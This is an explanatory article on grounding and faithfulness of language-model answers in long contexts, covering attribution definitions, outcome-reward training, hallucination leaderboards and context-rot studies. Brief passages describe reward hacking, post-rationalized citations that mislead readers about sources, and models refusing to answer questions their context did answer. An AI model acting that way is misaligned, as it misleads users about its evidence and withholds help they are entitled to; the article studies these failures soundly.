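# Whether language-model answers stay supported by their evidence in long contexts and under final-answer training

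## What does it mean for an answer to be supported by its evidence?

An answer from a language model is *supported* by its evidence when every claim in the answer is stated in that evidence or follows from it. *Evidence* means the documents or passages the model has to answer from, whether a person supplied them or the model retrieved them. Papers also call this kind of support *grounding* or *context faithfulness*. It matters because people increasingly use models to read for them. A lawyer who asks a model about a contract wants to know what that contract provides. An answer drawn from the model's general knowledge of contracts is of limited use to her, even if it is true.

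A model works from the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The window holds the question, any instructions and the documents. Sometimes the user pastes in the documents, and sometimes software searches a collection and inserts the passages that best match the question. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model writes its output one token at a time, and each new token joins the window. Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, a step-by-step text also called a chain of thought, before giving the answer.

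A model can also draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its numerical weights. Papers call this parametric memory. An answer can come from the context window, parametric memory or both, and the finished text does not show which.

### A lease and its notice period

Suppose a tenant has a 140-page office lease. Clause 31.2 allows the tenant to end the lease on 31 December 2028 by giving the landlord at least six months' written notice. The tenant asks a model how much notice the lease requires. Someone who knows the lease has written down a reference answer, "six months". An answer is *correct* when it matches the reference answer, whether or not the evidence supports it.

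| What the context window contains | The model's answer | Correct? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole lease, including clause 31.2 | Six months | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty pages on rent and repairs, without clause 31.2 | Six months, guessed because it is a common period in commercial leases | Yes | No |
| Only a letting agent's summary, which misstates the period as three months | Three months | No | Yes |
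| The whole lease | One month, a period familiar from home rentals | No | No |

The guess made from the pages on rent and repairs is right by coincidence. If this lease had required nine months, the same guess would have been wrong, and the tenant could not have told that from the answer. Given only those twenty pages, the supported reply is that they do not contain a notice period. An automatic grader that compares replies with "six months" would mark that reply wrong and the guess right.

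In the case of the agent's summary, the fault lies in the document. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support without requiring the source to be reliable. Under its framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, a source text *P* supports a statement *s* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". "According to the agent's summary, the tenant must give three months' notice" passes this test. Whether the summary deserves trust has to be measured separately. Support is therefore not always what a user needs most. A model that knew the summary to be unreliable and answered "six months" would serve the tenant better, though its answer would have no support in the context window.

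A short answer such as "six months" makes a claim only when read with its question, so Rashkin and colleagues expand each answer into a full sentence before testing it. In their example, a system has told a user about George Harrison's first solo album and then answers a further question with "he was 25 years old". The sentence to test is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. In the lease example, the sentence is that the tenant must give at least six months' written notice to end the lease. If the lease mentioned "six months" only in a clause about returning the deposit, it would not support that sentence.

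The definition also covers what follows from the evidence. A source that gives Harrison's birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 at the release, although his age doesn't appear in it. Likewise, clause 31.2 supports the statement that 30 June 2028 is the last day for giving notice. It is harder to decide how much outside knowledge an inference may use. Rashkin and colleagues describe a text that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To conclude from it that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy. Reasonable people will disagree about how much outside knowledge to allow, and the "chosen level of confidence" in the definition leaves room for this.

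### Reasoning traces and citations

The same test works for a single step of a reasoning trace. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) count a step as supported if every claim it introduces is either directly supported by the documents or a valid deduction from them alone. Suppose the model has the whole lease and writes that clause 12 sets a notice period of six months, when clause 12 concerns repairs. The final answer is correct and the lease supports it, but the step that led to it is unsupported. Pham and colleagues found that correct answers often rest on unsupported steps.

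Written reasoning is *process-faithful* when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Process-faithfulness and support can each occur without the other. A model might settle on six months because that is the usual period, then write a trace that quotes clause 31.2 accurately and concludes "six months". The lease supports every step, but the trace is not process-faithful because the clause played no part in producing the answer. If the trace instead read "Leases of this kind usually require six months, so the answer is six months", it would be process-faithful, but nothing in the lease would support its premise.

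Citations raise a similar problem, because readers take a citation to mean that the answer came from the cited passage, and it may not have. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. They observe that most earlier evaluation checked for support but not for a causal effect. They call the characteristic failure *post-rationalization*, in which the model produces an answer from parametric memory and then looks for a passage to cite, perhaps just by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe it the same way in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

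A post-rationalized citation may still support the answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model that already knows the answer can cite a document that names Berlin as the capital, or one that merely praises Berlin's night-life. Wallat and colleagues use this example to show that a reader who sees only the output would notice a problem only with the night-life citation. In the lease example, a model that guessed six months and then attached clause 31.2 gives the same answer and citation as a model that read the clause carefully. Someone would have to change the clause to tell them apart. If the period were changed to nine months, only the model that relied on the clause would change its answer.

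This harms people who treat the citation as a sign that the model used the document and so do not check the answer. A tenant who looks up clause 31.2 will find the six months there and is not harmed. Wallat and colleagues are particularly concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that checking is hard. A model that habitually answers from memory will also go wrong on an unusual lease, and its record on ordinary leases does not reveal this.

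Researchers use "faithfulness" inconsistently, to mean support by the documents, agreement between the trace and the model's real process, or causal use of the cited passage. These need separate tests. Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model can accurately describe its search and still attribute the result to the wrong passage.

### Training on the final answer

How a model uses documents depends partly on how its developers trained it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. In earlier practice, the scores came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training that replaces this second model with a checking function. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts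 the final number from the answer, compares it with the known solution, and gives a fixed reward if they match and zero otherwise.

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. RLVR can also use other rewards. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes rewards with separate components for correctness, grounding and appropriate refusal. But outcome rewards are simple and easy to compute, and there is a serious case for them. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for using a set format, and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The developers suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also distrusted learned graders because they had seen them fail through *reward hacking*, in which a model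 scores well on the measured reward but fails at what the reward was meant to represent.

DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one credit relative to the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Papers call *A* the advantage. Positive credit makes that answer's text more likely in future, and negative credit makes it less likely.

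If two of eight answers to the tenant's question are "six months" and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer then gets a credit of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, whose formula *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives in full. Some implementations, including the one in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), divide by the sample standard deviation instead, which gives credits of about +1.62 and −0.54.

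If a fraction *p* of the group is correct, each correct answer gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*). Each correct answer therefore gets more credit when fewer answers are correct, and a single correct answer among eight gets about +2.65. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit. Suppose one of the two correct answers came from a trace that found and read clause 31.2, and the other from a guess about commercial leases. Every token in both gets +1.73. Now suppose one of the six wrong answers also found clause 31.2 and quoted it correctly, but then gave "three months" through a slip at the end. Every token in that answer gets −0.58, including the ones that found the right clause. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, likewise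 criticizes outcome rewards for giving a lucky guess the same reward as careful analysis.

If guesses fail more often, reading will still get more reward than guessing over many leases, and training on outcomes will favour it. But that preference is only as strong as the difference in success rates, which almost vanishes when the usual answer is nearly always right.

### Search agents

A *search agent* is a model that issues search queries, reads the results and answers over several turns. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a widely used example in versions of 3 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026. The model reasons in writing and, when it lacks knowledge, writes a query between two markers. Software then runs the query and appends the results to the context. This repeats until the model answers or reaches its action limit. The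 training update applies only to the tokens the model wrote, which are its reasoning, queries and answer, and skips the retrieved text. The only reward is for a final answer that exactly matches the reference.

To answer the tenant's question, such an agent would search the lease and ten years of correspondence. A query for "notice" might return clauses on notices of repair and of rent review. Another might return clause 31.2 and the letting agent's mistaken summary. By the time the model answers, its context window contains two different notice periods and a lot of text unrelated to either.

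An agent like this can give poorly supported answers for two reasons. During use, its context keeps growing, and it must find the few relevant lines among everything else its searches returned. During training, the reward depends on the answer and not on which passage it came from, as Khan and Bhuyan observe of search agents generally. This practice assumes that training for correct answers also teaches a model to search well, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) calls questionable and little studied. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) goes further and argues that pure outcome rewards leave shortcuts and invented facts undetected.

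Search agents face these pressures together because the model's queries determine how much text enters the context window, and the outcome reward shapes those queries. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent answers correctly from memory after a redundant search, the search gets the same positive credit as the answer. Training can therefore encourage searches that lengthen the context without contributing to the answer.

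## How is support measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

A program can check whether an answer is correct by comparing it with the reference answer. Checking support is harder because it also requires reading the evidence. Researchers have four main ways to do it. They can run an *entailment model* (a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another), ask a second language model to grade the output, pay people to label it, or change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too. The best-known test of long-context models measures whether a model can find a fact, so it uses none of these methods.

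### Hidden-fact tests

In a "needle in a haystack" test, the tester inserts one sentence into a long text and asks the model about it. For example, the tester might add "The access code for the bicycle store is 7412" to the 140-page lease and ask for the code. The tester then varies the text's length and the sentence's position, and counts how often the model gives the right code.

The tester invented the code, so the model cannot have learned it in training, and a right answer is good evidence that the model found the sentence. But the task is easy, because the question repeats the words of the sentence, nothing else in the lease looks like a code for a bicycle store, and the answer needs no inference. A pass doesn't show what the model would do if the lease contained no code, or whether it would follow clause 31.2 if that clause set an unusual notice period. A failure is more informative,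 because a model that cannot find a sentence cannot base its answer on it.

Mai and Attia (2025) call the hidden-fact test relatively simple but note that earlier long-context models failed it. Two of the five tasks in their Stanford leaderboard, *HELM Long Context*, come from RULER, a benchmark that extends the test to 13 tasks covering retrieval, tracing a chain of linked facts, aggregation and question answering. The two they chose use questions from SQuAD and HotPotQA, older question sets built on Wikipedia. These questions are closer to real reading than the hidden-fact test, but a model may remember facts from Wikipedia, so a right answer no longer shows that it found the passage.

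### Entailment models and Vectara's leaderboard

An entailment model scores how well a source text supports a claim. Given clause 31.2 and the sentence "The tenant must give at least six months' written notice", a good model returns a score near 1. If "six months" is changed to "three months", it returns a score near 0. The user chooses a cut-off and treats claims that score below it as unsupported. Scoring takes little enough computation to repeat over thousands of outputs. But the model gives no reason for its score, so a user who doubts it has to check the source.

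HHEM is a widely cited entailment model made by Vectara, a company that sells tools for retrieval-augmented generation. Vectara uses it to run a public leaderboard of "hallucination", which here means text that the source does not support. Each language model on the leaderboard summarizes the same articles, and HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals do not count towards this rate, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate, which would show whether a model kept its hallucination rate low by refusing to summarize difficult articles.

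The instructions to the models include "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." These instructions set a narrower standard than the usual definition of support, which includes whatever follows from the source. If a summary of the lease gave 30 June 2028 as the last day for notice, it would break the instruction not to infer, even though that date follows from the lease.

Vectara replaced its original set of 1,000 articles in late 2025 because the leading models all scored near the top. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are technically difficult. In the launch results, hallucination rates were much higher than on the old set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest reasoning model, had 13.6% and missed the top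 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which also write reasoning traces, all exceeded 10%. Rates were higher on difficult articles and tended to rise with article length. These models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of these patterns than of how any current model performs.

The leaderboard cannot show that reasoning makes models less faithful to a document, because the models also differ in size, training and style. Summary length could account for part of the pattern too. The instructions allow a summary to run to 20% of the original, so a longer article permits a longer summary with more claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported and one unsupported claim is enough to fail the summary, a summary with 10 claims fails 9.6% of the time and one with 30 claims fails 26% of the time, even though the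 error rate per claim is the same. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which allow a partial check of this explanation.

Another reason for caution is that Vectara sells HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, and recommends both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's verdicts. Every rate on the leaderboard depends on one classifier and one cut-off.

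### How well the detectors agree with people

Vectara's own researchers, working with several universities, have published some of the best evidence on how often such classifiers go wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 summaries, written by ten language models from 66 passages. Because obvious errors are easy to catch, the researchers chose passages with summaries on which five automatic detectors had disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, then marked the unsupported parts.

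The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it catches and the share of sound summaries it passes. Tossing a coin would score 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%. Among the GPT models used as judges, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 57.7%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.9%. These figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately picked cases on which detectors disagree. On two less selective benchmarks, Bao and colleagues put the accuracy of such detectors below 80%.

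Errors of that size can distort a leaderboard considerably. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries really do contain unsupported material, and the detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the sound ones. The leaderboard would then show

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%

and about 70% of the flagged summaries would be sound. A second model with a true rate of 10% would show 17%. The order of the two models is right, but the first looks almost three times worse than it is. The order could go wrong as well if the detector raised more false alarms on one model's style of writing, perhaps because that model paraphrases more.

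Bao and colleagues found that their human ranking of the ten models broadly matched Vectara's, and the top three were the same when they counted only the clearly harmful errors. So HHEM may be more useful for comparing models than for judging a single summary. But the check covers only models from 2024 and short passages, half of them between 106 and 380 words long. It doesn't show whether HHEM is reliable on documents of 32,000 tokens, where a rising hallucination rate could come from the models, the classifier or both.

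People also disagree about what counts as an error. When the annotators first worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion it reached 0.75 for the clearest cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but it fell to 0.58 when a middle category of "questionable" statements was included. Bao and colleagues also added a "benign" category for statements that go beyond the passage but that a reader would accept, often because they are true. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries failed and it ranked fourth. When questionable and benign ones counted too, 84% failed and it tied for seventh. A user who wants a helpful summary might prefer the first count, but true additions from outside the document are still unsupported, which matters to someone who needs to know what the document contains.

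### Model judges

A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's output. Given the evidence, the output and written instructions, it returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. Unlike a typical entailment model, it can apply a new definition of support written into its instructions, and a person can read its explanation to find where it went wrong. But its verdicts depend on which model does the judging and how the instructions are worded. A judge may also have the same weaknesses as the model it grades, particularly if both come from the same developer.

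Vectara has tried to improve on HHEM with FaithJudge, a model judge whose prompt includes examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which introduces FaithJudge, these examples make the judge substantially more reliable. They also make it dependent on existing human annotations. When the researchers tested how accuracy changed with the number of examples, the ten-example prompt included the human annotations of the same summary being judged. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) marks the ten-example result with an asterisk.

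On FaithJudge's own leaderboard, which covers question answering and turning data into text as well as summarization, reasoning models do not look worse. The poster lists hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before answering, and 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o, which do not. The poster shows only selected models, and the two leaderboards differ in their documents, tasks and judges. Even so, the contrast is a good reason not to treat "reasoning models hallucinate more" as a general finding. That claim may hold only for summaries of long, difficult articles, or it may partly reflect how HHEM scores the way these models write.

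### Labelling each reasoning step

HHEM and FaithJudge grade the finished output, while the GRACE benchmark of Pham and colleagues checks whether each step of the reasoning trace is supported by the evidence.

The questions came from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to link facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReClor, taken from the GMAT and LSAT admissions tests, and LogiQA, taken from Chinese civil service exams, require deductions from a short text. The researchers used a model to filter out exam questions that nobody could answer from the text alone, which removed 65% of ReClor. Ten models then answered the questions step by step. Eight were open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, and two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They produced about 160,000 traces with more than 640,000 steps.

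Pham and colleagues derived their error types from the errors themselves instead of choosing them in advance. They had a model describe, in its own words, what was wrong with each of more than 30,000 faulty steps. Software grouped similar descriptions into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight types. Four types are failures to report the documents accurately, and four are failures of deduction. The examples below apply these types to the lease.

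| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | No document supports the claim | "The landlord must acknowledge the notice within 14 days", when the lease has no such rule |
| Contradiction | The claim opposes an explicit statement | "The lease requires three months' notice" |
| Confusion | Real information goes with the wrong thing | "Clause 12 sets the notice period", when clause 12 concerns repairs |
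| Evidence neglect | The step reports something as missing that is there | "The lease does not give a notice period" |
| Reversed reasoning | The step turns a condition around | "Late notice keeps the lease running, so if the lease is running, notice was late" |
| Wrong argument reading | The step mistakes what an argument claims | Taking the landlord's reason for a rent increase as the landlord's conclusion |
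| Rule violation | The step ignores a stated condition | Accepting notice by telephone when the lease requires writing |
| Overreaching claim | The conclusion is stronger than its premises | "The tenant may leave in 2028, so the tenant will leave in 2028" |

The researchers repeated the whole process with Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different developer, to test whether these types were an artefact of Qwen3.5-27B, which wrote the original descriptions. They arrived at the same eight types, but the frequencies were less stable, so the list of types is more trustworthy than any one model's count of them. When they sorted Gemma's descriptions into the original types, reversed reasoning made up 13% of the deductive errors, compared with 26% for Qwen's.

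Three model judges labelled every step. In 79.2% of cases, all three agreed on whether the step was supported, and in 62.1% they also agreed on the error type. Some of this agreement may reflect shared mistakes, since two of the judges were Qwen models of the same generation and both had also written some of the traces.

For the test set, Pham and colleagues turned to people. Four trained annotators worked in pairs, each labelling every step independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

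*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of steps on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was supported and 0.75 for the error type. If both annotators marked 40% of steps as unsupported, chance agreement would be 52%, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on about 91% of steps. Trained annotators with a detailed scheme can evidently apply this definition of support consistently.

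The test set has 437 traces and 2,044 steps. Among traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer (51.6% for the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% for the exam questions). A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. These are percentages of traces with an unsupported step, so they don't show what share of all correct answers rest on one. Some of the unsupported steps may also not have affected the answer, and a guess at a multiple-choice exam question is sometimes right.

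To make the test set difficult, the researchers built it from traces on which the model judges disagreed, so its rates are not those of ordinary use. Unsupported steps made up 44% to 49% of the steps on the Wikipedia questions and about 30% on the exam questions, but a random sample would have included many traces that were clearly sound and others that were clearly wrong. The 49.5% figure could be higher or lower for ordinary traces. Contested errors may be subtle ones that don't change the answer, in which case it would be lower.

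The human labels can also be used to grade the judges. Pham and colleagues used the F1 score, which falls when a judge misses errors or raises false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.5 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 78.5, Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.8. How the researchers set the task could matter more than the choice among the three best judges. Gemma's score dropped to 68.8 when they removed the list of error types from its prompt, and to 67.3 when they showed it the trace one step at a time instead of all at once. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better one step at a time, so neither format suits every judge. Training helped small models a good deal. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 49.6 to 71.2 after training on GRACE's machine-labelled examples, and the researchers used a similar model to supply a reward in a reinforcement-learning experiment.

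These scores are for difficult steps, and a judge would probably do better on ordinary ones. But a high score on GRACE does not show that a judge can check a step against a 140-page lease, because the median Wikipedia question in GRACE came with only 1,562 words of text and the median exam question with 128.

### Changing the evidence

Entailment models, model judges and annotators compare one text with another, so they cannot show whether the model used a passage or guessed. To find out, a tester asks the question with the original document, changes the relevant passage, asks again and compares the answers. Pham and colleagues place such counterfactual methods in a separate line of research, on process-faithfulness, where researchers also test whether the content of a reasoning trace is causally linked to the model's decision. Wallat and colleagues adapted the approach to citations by planting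 text for a model to cite.

Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the tester needs to repeat the test many times. Suppose a model answers "six months" in all 20 runs with the original lease. When the tester changes the period in clause 31.2 to nine months, the model answers "nine months" in 13 runs and "six months" in 7. The clause clearly affects the answer, but something else outweighs it in about a third of the runs with the edited lease.

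If the model still answers "six months" after the lease clause is edited, it may not be answering from memory. If a covering letter in the same file also mentions six months, the model could have read both passages and answered from the letter. To rule this out, the tester would have to change every passage that bears on the answer, which is hard in a long file. The edit also creates a conflict between the clause and what the model expects. The model might rely on the clause when it gives the expected six months, but fall back on what is common when the clause gives an unusual figure. The test therefore shows how the model behaves under conflict, which may differ from its ordinary behaviour.

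Text can influence an answer without supporting it. If changing clause 12, on repairs, altered the model's answer about notice, then clause 12 influenced the answer, but that influence would be an error because a clause on repairs isn't evidence about notice.

### Choosing a measure

Results from these methods are not interchangeable. Vectara's 13.6% is a share of summaries, and the 49.5% in GRACE is a share of traces already known to contain an unsupported step. Two tests are needed to establish both that the lease supports an answer and that the model got the answer from the lease. One compares the answer with the lease, and the other changes the lease to see whether the answer changes.

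| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find a stated fact in a long text? | Hidden-fact test | Little or no inference, and nothing competes with the hidden fact |
| Which of many models adds the most unsupported material? | Entailment model, with output lengths reported | One classifier's errors affect every score |
| Does this document support this answer, including by inference? | Strong model judge, checked against human labels on similar documents | Verdicts shift with the judge and its instructions |
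| Which reasoning step went wrong, and how? | Human step labels | Slow and costly, and so far mostly on short texts |
| Did the model use this passage? | Change the passage and ask again | Other passages can mask the effect, and influence is not support |

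## How much do answers lose support as the input grows?

A longer input can lead to three kinds of wrong answer. If the tenant gives a model the 140-page lease and ten years of correspondence, then asks about notice, the model may miss clause 31.2 and answer that the documents give no notice period. It may instead answer "three months", which comes from the clause on rent reviews. If the tenant asks which parking space comes with the office, and no document mentions parking, the model may invent a number. A tenant who is told that the answer is missing may check the lease, but a wrong or invented answer gives no reason to check. Many tests combine these failures in a single accuracy score, although some increase faster than others as the input grows.

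*Context rot* is the decline in a model's reliability as its input grows. Roig (2026) recounts in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* that by 2024 researchers had found that models struggled to use facts in the middle of a long input. Researchers had also found, using the extended hidden-fact test RULER, that many models advertised as handling 32,000 tokens or more did not perform satisfactorily at that length.

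### Keeping the task the same

Longer tests are often harder because they give the model more to compare or add up. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to separate length from difficulty by keeping the question and the relevant sentence fixed and changing only the amount of other text. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3, which were among the leading models of July 2025 but are well behind those of late 2026. Chroma makes a database for retrieving passages, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do better with less text, but it published its code so that others could repeat the tests.

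Most of the experiments extend the hidden-fact test. The background text came from Paul Graham's essays or from scientific papers. For the essays, the question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The researchers wrote eight different sentences that answered it, some close to the wording of the question and others more remote. They measured closeness by cosine similarity: software turns each text into a list of numbers, and the measure is

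cos(*q*, *s*) = (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| |*s*|)

where *q* and *s* are the lists for the question and the sentence. Texts with similar meanings usually score higher. The eight sentences ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. The researchers also searched the background text to confirm that it contained no other answer, then ran each combination at eight input lengths, with the sentence in 11 different positions.

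When the input was short, the better models answered correctly even from the sentences least similar to the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for less similar sentences. The same could happen with a lease. If the question is about notice, "The tenant must give six months' notice" is a close match. "The term shall end on the expiry of two quarters following service" gives the same period without using the question's words, and a model that answers correctly from it on a single page might miss it in a full file. Unlike the earlier research, Chroma found no notable effect of position on this task.

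The researchers then took a sentence that models usually found easily and added distractors to the input. Each distractor differed from the right answer in some detail: the advice came from a professor, was the worst advice, dated from high school, or was advice the writer no longer thought best. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. Chroma calls the wrong answers hallucinations, but many repeated a distractor. In those cases the model used real text that answered a different question, which is closer to the "confusion" error in GRACE than to invention.

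In a further test, each model answered 306 questions about earlier conversations twice, once with the full chat history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, averaging about 300. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores but did not close the gap. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

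The full histories in this comparison are longer, but they also contain passages that look relevant and are not. Researchers still dispute whether length itself or the content of the added text makes models do worse. Chroma's own results show that content matters to some extent, since all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the background text. Accuracy fell with length even when models only had to copy a run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. The runs grew to 10,000 words, though the output grew along with the input. Chroma describes the direction of these effects more fully than their size, and gives no average loss across models.

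### Asking for facts that do not exist

Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, measured the decline in 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models ranged from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters and dated from 2025 or earlier.

To detect invented answers about ordinary documents, somebody has to establish what the documents do not contain. Roig avoided this by starting from a database of made-up people, organizations and facts. Software filled in document templates from the database, without using a language model, and generated questions from the same data. The answer key therefore covers both what the documents contain and what they leave out, and a program can score every reply without a model judge. Because the facts are fictional, a model cannot answer from memory, whereas it might for questions about Wikipedia.

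The test has three kinds of question:

- Single-document questions ask for something that one document states.
- Aggregation questions require the model to combine several documents, for example by counting, adding or comparing.
- Probes have no answer. Some ask about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the documents, and others ask for a detail that a particular document omits.

If a model gives a specific answer to a probe about something that does not exist, it has invented that answer. Roig calls the error rate on all probes the fabrication rate. The single-document score does not distinguish overlooking a fact from getting it wrong, so Chroma's observations about models declining to answer and answering confidently are more informative on that point.

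Roig tested all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents, and also tested those that supported longer inputs with 128,000 tokens (26 models) and 200,000 tokens (11 models). Each configuration ran eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. The scores below come from the temperature that gave each model its best overall accuracy at each length.

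| Model | Overall accuracy at 32K / 128K / 200K tokens (%) | Fabrication rate at 32K / 128K / 200K tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.49 / 90.45 / not tested | 6.35 / 7.71 / not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.87 / 87.85 / 82.68 | 7.04 / 7.99 / 11.21 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.26 / 85.81 / 37.65 | 7.04 / 13.75 / 71.62 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 91.21 / 80.04 / 71.67 | 12.20 / 16.88 / 27.58 |
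| GLM 4.7 | 86.42 / 83.20 / 57.11 | 17.56 / 10.49 / 46.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.64 / 38.36 / not tested | 41.67 / 53.89 / not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.80 / 28.60 / not tested | 47.49 / 28.33 / not tested |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across the 26 models. Among the models that declined, GLM 4.7 lost the least, at 3.2 points, and Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, at 28.3. For the 11 models that were also tested at 200,000 tokens, the average loss from 32,000 tokens was 23.9 points.

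Fabrication grew more slowly at first. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models, and the median change was an increase of about 2.7 points. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the larger increases, from 41.67% to 53.89%. Judging by the scores, each of the three kinds of question made up about a third of the test, so this increase of 12.2 points would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points, so most of its decline must have come from questions that the documents do answer. These figures cast doubt on Roig's claim that rising fabrication drives much of the loss of accuracy.

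Aggregation questions probably account for a large share of that decline, because longer inputs give the model more documents to find and combine. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, for example, Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B's accuracy fell from 92.86% to 81.71% on single-document questions and from 93.07% to 60.70% on aggregation questions, while its fabrication rate rose from 12.20% to 27.58%. The median drop of 10.4 points therefore reflects both longer inputs and harder questions, and it overstates the drop a tenant should expect when asking about a single clause.

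All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had higher fabrication rates than at 32,000, with a median increase of about 11 percentage points. GLM 4.6 rose from 7.04% to 71.62%, although it officially supports inputs of 200,000 tokens. Even at the temperature that best suppressed fabrication, no model stayed below 10%, partly because four of the five models that did so at 128,000 tokens were not tested at 200,000.

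The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, gained 3.8 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens instead of declining. Roig attributes the gain to noise, since the model did so badly at both lengths. Its fabrication rate also fell by 19 points. The probes that measure fabrication are a third of the questions, so this alone would add about 6 points to its overall accuracy. A model can pass every probe by replying "the documents do not say" to everything, even if it can't answer the other questions. Llama 3.2 1B may therefore have become worse at the other questions and gained only because it answered fewer of the probes.

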